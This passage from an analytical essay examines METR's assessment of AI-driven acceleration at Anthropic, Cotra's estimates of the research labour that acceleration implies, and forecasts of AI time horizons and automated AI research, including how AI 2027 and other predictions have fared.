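The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR dates each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that released and unreleased models fit on the same timeline. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

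That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

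The baseline may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so any return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes another objection, that the scores of public models could show a single jump with the Mythos family and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A jump can easily make a fitted line steeper. Suppose an index rises by one point a month, plus one jump of eight points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to the year's monthly values would be about twice as steep as the old trend, although the underlying pace hadn't changed. Anthropic could produce such a jump by moving once to a larger class of model.

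If the speed-up was a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump, since adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR says more cautiously that these models make a lasting change more plausible. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the question harder to settle.

Most outsiders can't check much of this argument because they can see only the public models. On Epoch AI's index, a single straight line closely fitted the scores of the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026, and the first score far above that line came only in November.

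### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the deletions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the deletions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the deletions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

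METR could say where the redactions mattered, and Anthropic had no control over its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

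An earlier disclosure shows why it is useful for an outsider to read the private material. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have taken it to mean something much lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

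Records that a company selects can show that something is possible. OpenAI's agents do complete many multi-hour requests unaided, and it would be odd for researchers to spend thousands of dollars a day on agents that didn't help. Such records are much less reliable for estimating a growth rate, because the company chooses the measure, the dates and what counts as a success, and can stop publishing when the figures are disappointing. METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's own account, because people with no stake in Anthropic saw the data and looked for other explanations. But nobody else can repeat the analysis, so the twofold estimate depends unusually heavily on METR's judgment.

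The companies could fix part of this without giving away trade secrets by setting their definitions in advance, reporting on fixed dates and giving the share of uncertain cases. OpenAI says it wants a legal requirement for companies to track their progress publicly. Naam wants Anthropic to match OpenAI's level of detail.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in four steps. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the deleted evidence.

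The first treats capability as "effective compute", the product of training computation and the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth rates then add. If algorithms contribute a and computation contributes c to the old growth rate, and total growth speeds up s-fold while c stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by this factor:

s + (s − 1) · c / a

With s = 2, the factor is 3 if algorithms and computation previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if computation contributed half as much as algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues' estimated growth rates, 4.1-fold a year for computation and 2.8-fold for algorithms and data, would give a factor of 3.4. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step also assumes that a doubled slope on AECI means doubled growth in effective compute. Nobody has shown this for an index built from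 benchmark scores.

Cotra next asks how much more labour this requires. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't by itself speed up discovery in proportion. She assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to labour^½ × experimental computation^½. With no extra computation, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

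The result is very sensitive to the two exponents, which no one has measured. It also depends on σ, which again measures how easily one input can replace the other and equals 1 in a Cobb–Douglas function. The table assumes no extra computation.

| How labour and computation combine | Labour needed for 2 times the discovery | Labour needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
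| Labour has 70% of the weight, σ = 1 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Labour has 30% of the weight, σ = 1 | 10 times | 39 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 0 | impossible | impossible |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes two years' progress in one year reaches problems a year early, with fewer staff than it would otherwise have had. To keep up the faster pace, it needs more and more help from AI. Cotra therefore raises her estimate from between 4 and 9 to about 10, and says the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

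Finally, Cotra compares this figure with estimates from Anthropic's employees. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. She thinks the two figures line up surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which was reasonable given its experience with programmers' estimates.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a measure called serial labour acceleration. At a fourfold gain, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for technical employees who could do four hours' work in every hour. The speed-up has to apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as to code. A tenfold gain is therefore different from having ten times the staff, because a larger staff has to coordinate and many steps must happen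 in order.

The calculation greatly magnifies METR's uncertainty about the pace. If we use its 80% share for AI and assume that algorithms and computation previously contributed equally, then before the adjustment for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires only about twice the labour, a speed-up of 2 about 7 times, and a speed-up of 3 about 18 times. All three speed-ups are in the range METR considered plausible.

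The Redwood Research post called even a fourfold gain from Anthropic's models very unlikely. Anyone who still thinks so after METR's report has to reject one of Cotra's assumptions, conclude that Anthropic's progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, or conclude that AI caused less of the speedup.

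## What the trends imply for forecasts

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a target. In November 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching a target of 200 hours, or five working weeks, would take about ten months (2.9 doublings). METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months, which gives a range of about 6 to 14 months.

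### What moves the date

The table counts from 20 November 2026, when METR published its update, and adds a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. In the last two rows, each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

| Doubling time | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
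|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 6 months (May 2027) | 13 months (December 2027) |
| 3.6 months | 10 months (October 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 4.9 months | 14 months (January 2028) | 30 months (June 2029) |
| 7 months | 20 months (July 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| 3.6 months, shrinking by 10% each time | 9 months (September 2027) | 17 months (April 2028) |
| 3.6 months, shrinking by 20% each time | 9 months (August 2027) | 13 months (January 2028) |

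A shrinking doubling time hardly changes the date for 200 hours, because reaching that horizon takes fewer than three doublings. It brings the date for 2,000 hours forward by five to nine months. Taken literally, the trend in the last row would make the horizon infinite after 18 months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* considers growth to an infinite horizon not very well supported so far on METR's own measure, but better supported on a measure that compares models' reliability with people's.

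If AI models' time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach 200 hours in mid-2028, about ten months later than at the current pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027 but still gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

Kinniment and colleagues' own naive extrapolation gave July 2027, two to three months earlier than the ten-month calculation. A different starting date would be enough to explain the gap. If the model with the 27-hour horizon came out in early September, ten months from its release would end in July. A trend line can also pass above or below the best model's horizon. A line that reaches 200 hours in mid-July 2027 would have been at about 44 hours on the day METR published.

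Errors in the horizon itself have a larger effect. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in the human times equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by more than four months either way, about as much as the uncertainty in the growth rate does.

The choice of success rate affects the forecast most. If the best public model's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, its 80% horizon is only about five hours. Reaching 200 hours would take 5.3 more doublings, which would not be complete until mid-2028 even at the current pace.

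### How forecasts of the time horizon have fared

In 2025, METR published its first projection of when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). It chose that target partly because new employees start to produce value after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works as they do. Extrapolating the seven-month trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A trend fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave a date around the beginning of 2027, but METR had little confidence in that estimate because it was based on only seven models.

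Neither date has arrived, but the slow line implies a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026, and the fast line implies more than 100 hours. The horizon METR reported is about two doublings above the slow line and two below the fast one.

Ryan Greenblatt expected in August 2025 that horizons would double every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of that year, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. She set the median somewhat above the old trend because growth might have sped up.

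| Forecast | Made | Horizon expected in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, seven-month trend | March 2025 | about 7 hours |
| ryan_greenblatt, 170-day doublings | August 2025 | about 16 hours |
| Informal poll of METR staff | late 2025 | a little over 20 hours |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| METR's result for public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

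(The rows for METR's trend and for Greenblatt are calculated from their growth rates. The other forecasts are for the end of the year, by which time METR's pace would bring the record to about 35 hours.)

Most of these forecasts were too low, partly because METR changed its tasks. Greenblatt started from GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes. Applying his growth rate to METR's later figure of 214 minutes gives a horizon of about 24 hours. So his guess about the pace was close, although it would have looked too slow to anyone who compared only the published numbers.

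Cotra revised her January forecast in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Yet METR's figure is now much closer to her January forecast than to her revision. At 3.6 months per doubling, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours would have grown to 74 hours by November, while the most cautious reanalysis, which put it at 5 hours 20 minutes, would have led to 33 hours. The new suite has different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the 12-hour figure was too high, but it shows how far one noisy measurement near the top of a suite can throw off a forecast.

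Cotra also made the narrower claim that agents could already do some extremely well-specified software tasks that take people more than a hundred hours. Epoch AI's MirrorCode results supported that claim in June.

### AI 2027 and other scenarios

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities during 2027. According to readers in tdo's thread, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The record rose from about 64% when the scenario appeared to 75% by that date, about half of the predicted gain. A model that had not memorised answers probably could not have reached 85%, because flawed problems limit such models to about 84%.

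One of the scenario's curves also put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. If the best public models are now at about five hours, they didn't pass four hours until the autumn of 2026, so on this measure too, the scenario predicted progress about twice as fast as it actually was.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, averaged over the scenario's quantitative predictions. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised that to between 70% and 90%. An event that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive in May 2029 at 65% of the pace and in August 2028 at 80%.

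In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) checked 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. It rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 had no clear verdict yet, and ten of the 27 were only "on track", so the count could still change a lot. The predictions that can be checked early also tend to be the easier ones, because the scenario becomes much stranger as it goes on.

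Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its eight major predictions on track, one wrong and four unresolved. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which concerned who would have powerful models rather than how fast they would improve.

Anthropic has predicted an equally early date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That date has not yet passed, but when Epoch AI tested models on its own office work in November, none met the standard for its employees.

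The State of AI Report, an annual review, has the longest systematic record of forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, which the report grades a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes. The hit rate is hard to interpret because the forecasts carry no probabilities. Someone who predicts only what is nearly certain can score 95%, while 48% could be excellent for bold predictions. We also can't tell from the hit rate whether the failed forecasts overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress, which matters most here.

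### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. A main reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By the spring of 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because METR's doubling time had shortened.

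The largest change in forecasts came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

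Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI, which is the doubled pace divided by the 1.2 expected without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although horizons had lagged well behind that scenario. If both measurements are right, AI speeds up research at shorter horizons than the scenario assumed.

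They arrived at the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
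| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use Anthropic's figures, METR's reading of those figures, or both. The straight-line extensions also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if one occurred. The employees' estimates, on the other hand, may be too generous.

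The February date also has a weakness, because Lifland and colleagues based it on the few runs of their model that matched a surprising observation. If METR's central estimate is too high, those runs have unrealistically fast settings. If the overall pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's own effect would be about 1.2, and there would be little reason to change the forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold effect in May, which implies slower growth since then, their model gave a later date.

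Some forecasts still have longer timelines. In February, Thomas Kwa described a simple model for METR in which AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032. He made it before the evidence from Anthropic, so it is more an example of the range of views early in the year than a considered answer to the new forecasts.

### If acceleration compounds

All these extrapolations depend on an assumption about what happens after research speeds up. Cotra argues that a reasonable default is for the speed-up to keep growing, since better models help researchers build still better ones. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

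A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, so progress that used to take a year takes six months. Suppose also that each time this much progress is made, the pace is multiplied by the same factor.

| Each old year's worth of progress multiplies the pace by | Time for five old years' worth |
|---|---|
| 1 (no further acceleration) | 30 months |
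| 1.2 | 22 months |
| 1.5 | 16 months |
| 2 | 12 months |

If the pace of progress doubles for each successive year's worth of progress at the old rate, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three, and the third one and a half, so the total never exceeds a year. If the pace instead rises by a factor of 1.2 each time, the total approaches five years. Nobody has measured this factor. METR's report covers one change of pace at one company, which is not enough to tell whether the next change will be as large.

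The most obvious limit on the pace of progress is computing power for experiments. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace would take about nine times the research labour, if algorithms and training computation contribute equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow. Quadrupling the pace would take 49 times the original labour, and reaching eight times the pace would take 225 times. Each further doubling therefore needs about five times as much effective labour as the one before. AI labour might grow quickly enough to meet that need, but a constant gain in capability need not keep doubling the pace.

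Better research taste could relieve the shortage, because an AI that chose better experiments would need fewer of them for each discovery. This is why Lifland and colleagues give research taste so much weight. Current models' results on METR's tests of judgment are not encouraging, though the models have improved at designing evaluations within a year.

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion from the public report, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that bottlenecks are distant or merely failed to find any nearby. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met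 that threshold.

### Other reasons to expect slower progress

Training computation cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever. Greenblatt expected growth to start slowing around 2029, as it becomes harder to keep multiplying the amount. A slowdown then would matter little for forecasts about 2027, but a good deal for forecasts that extend the trend to years-long tasks at the old pace. Better algorithms could offset part of the slowdown, and automated research could offset more.

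Training data for long tasks may become scarce, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task and a score for each. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need 40 hours for one attempt at a task that takes a person 200 hours, so a company would collect long attempts slowly and learn little from each. Cotra suggests a possible way round this, which is to divide long projects among agents. Several people can usefully share a month-long software project, though not an hour of debugging, and year-long projects are nearly always shared. If agents could reliably manage 80-hour pieces, other agents might plan the project, hand out the pieces and keep the records.

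She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and persistent enough to keep far more thorough records than people do, so she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

Many jobs also require people to learn as they go, and in 2025 some observers thought models were hard to use like employees mainly because they couldn't do this. The limitation is still serious, but it is a weaker argument for long delays than it was. Frontier models gained nothing from practice on Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026, but by October they clearly improved with it.

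The strongest objection is that progress on automatically checked tasks may not carry over to work where success is harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review calls how far it carries over the central question. One reply is that computers can check most research tasks, and that people can supply the judgment while agents do the rest. This fits METR's account of Anthropic, where AI mostly helps researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. That account supports a forecast of faster research with people in charge, but not yet one of a company dismissing all its researchers.

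Naam rejects the forecasts for 2027 partly because of the gap he found between benchmarks and real requests. He calculates that the 80% horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is about 22 hours, 111 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI measures internally. But 22 hours is about four times the horizon that METR's suite gives, so only part of that 111-fold ratio reflects the difference between benchmarks and real work. Naam also responds to the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which nobody can check while Anthropic withholds comparable data.

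### From a benchmark to the economy

A horizon of 200 hours in late 2027 would mean that models succeed at half of some very long tasks that come with full instructions and can be checked. An employer handing over such work needs a higher success rate or a cheap way to find the failures. The horizon at 80% success is now five hours. It would take about five doublings to reach a month, which would happen in May 2028 at METR's current pace.

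Even then, completing these tasks would not amount to doing a whole job. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that it would probably take around two more years from that point to fully automate research engineering, the work of building and running experiments. He allowed another three months to a year and a half for the rest of AI research, including choosing what to study. Adding these estimates to May 2028 puts the full automation of AI research between August 2030 and November 2031.

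Lifland and colleagues expect much the same thing in 2027. Both calculations are consistent with METR's trend, so the disagreement is mainly about how good a model must be at benchmark tasks before it can replace researchers. Greenblatt expected the gaps to be shorter if month-long tasks came before 2028, and METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that he underestimated how much a weaker model could help. But nobody has seen how long it takes to get from faster research to research without people.

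The AI Futures Project has stopped relying mainly on time horizons for this step. In its August update, it preferred to base forecasts on how much AI speeds up coding, because the speed-up that would correspond to full automation is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon. This avoids having to decide whether an automated programmer needs a horizon of a month or ten years. But it introduces a different problem, because people have judged their own speed-up badly whenever METR has checked.

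A forecast for AI research then has to be extended to other work, and AI companies have unusually good conditions for automation. Their records are digital, their staff understand the models and get early access to the best ones, and a computer can often check the results. A hospital or a building firm has few of these advantages. Models that beat top experts at virtually every task would remove some of the obstacles, but the medical trials suggest that people would also need time to learn to use them well.

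The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, but they also urge companies and governments to slow down through an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. A one-year pause would delay every date in this section by more than the gap between the dates when AI would reach a 200-hour horizon at METR's fast and slow growth rates.
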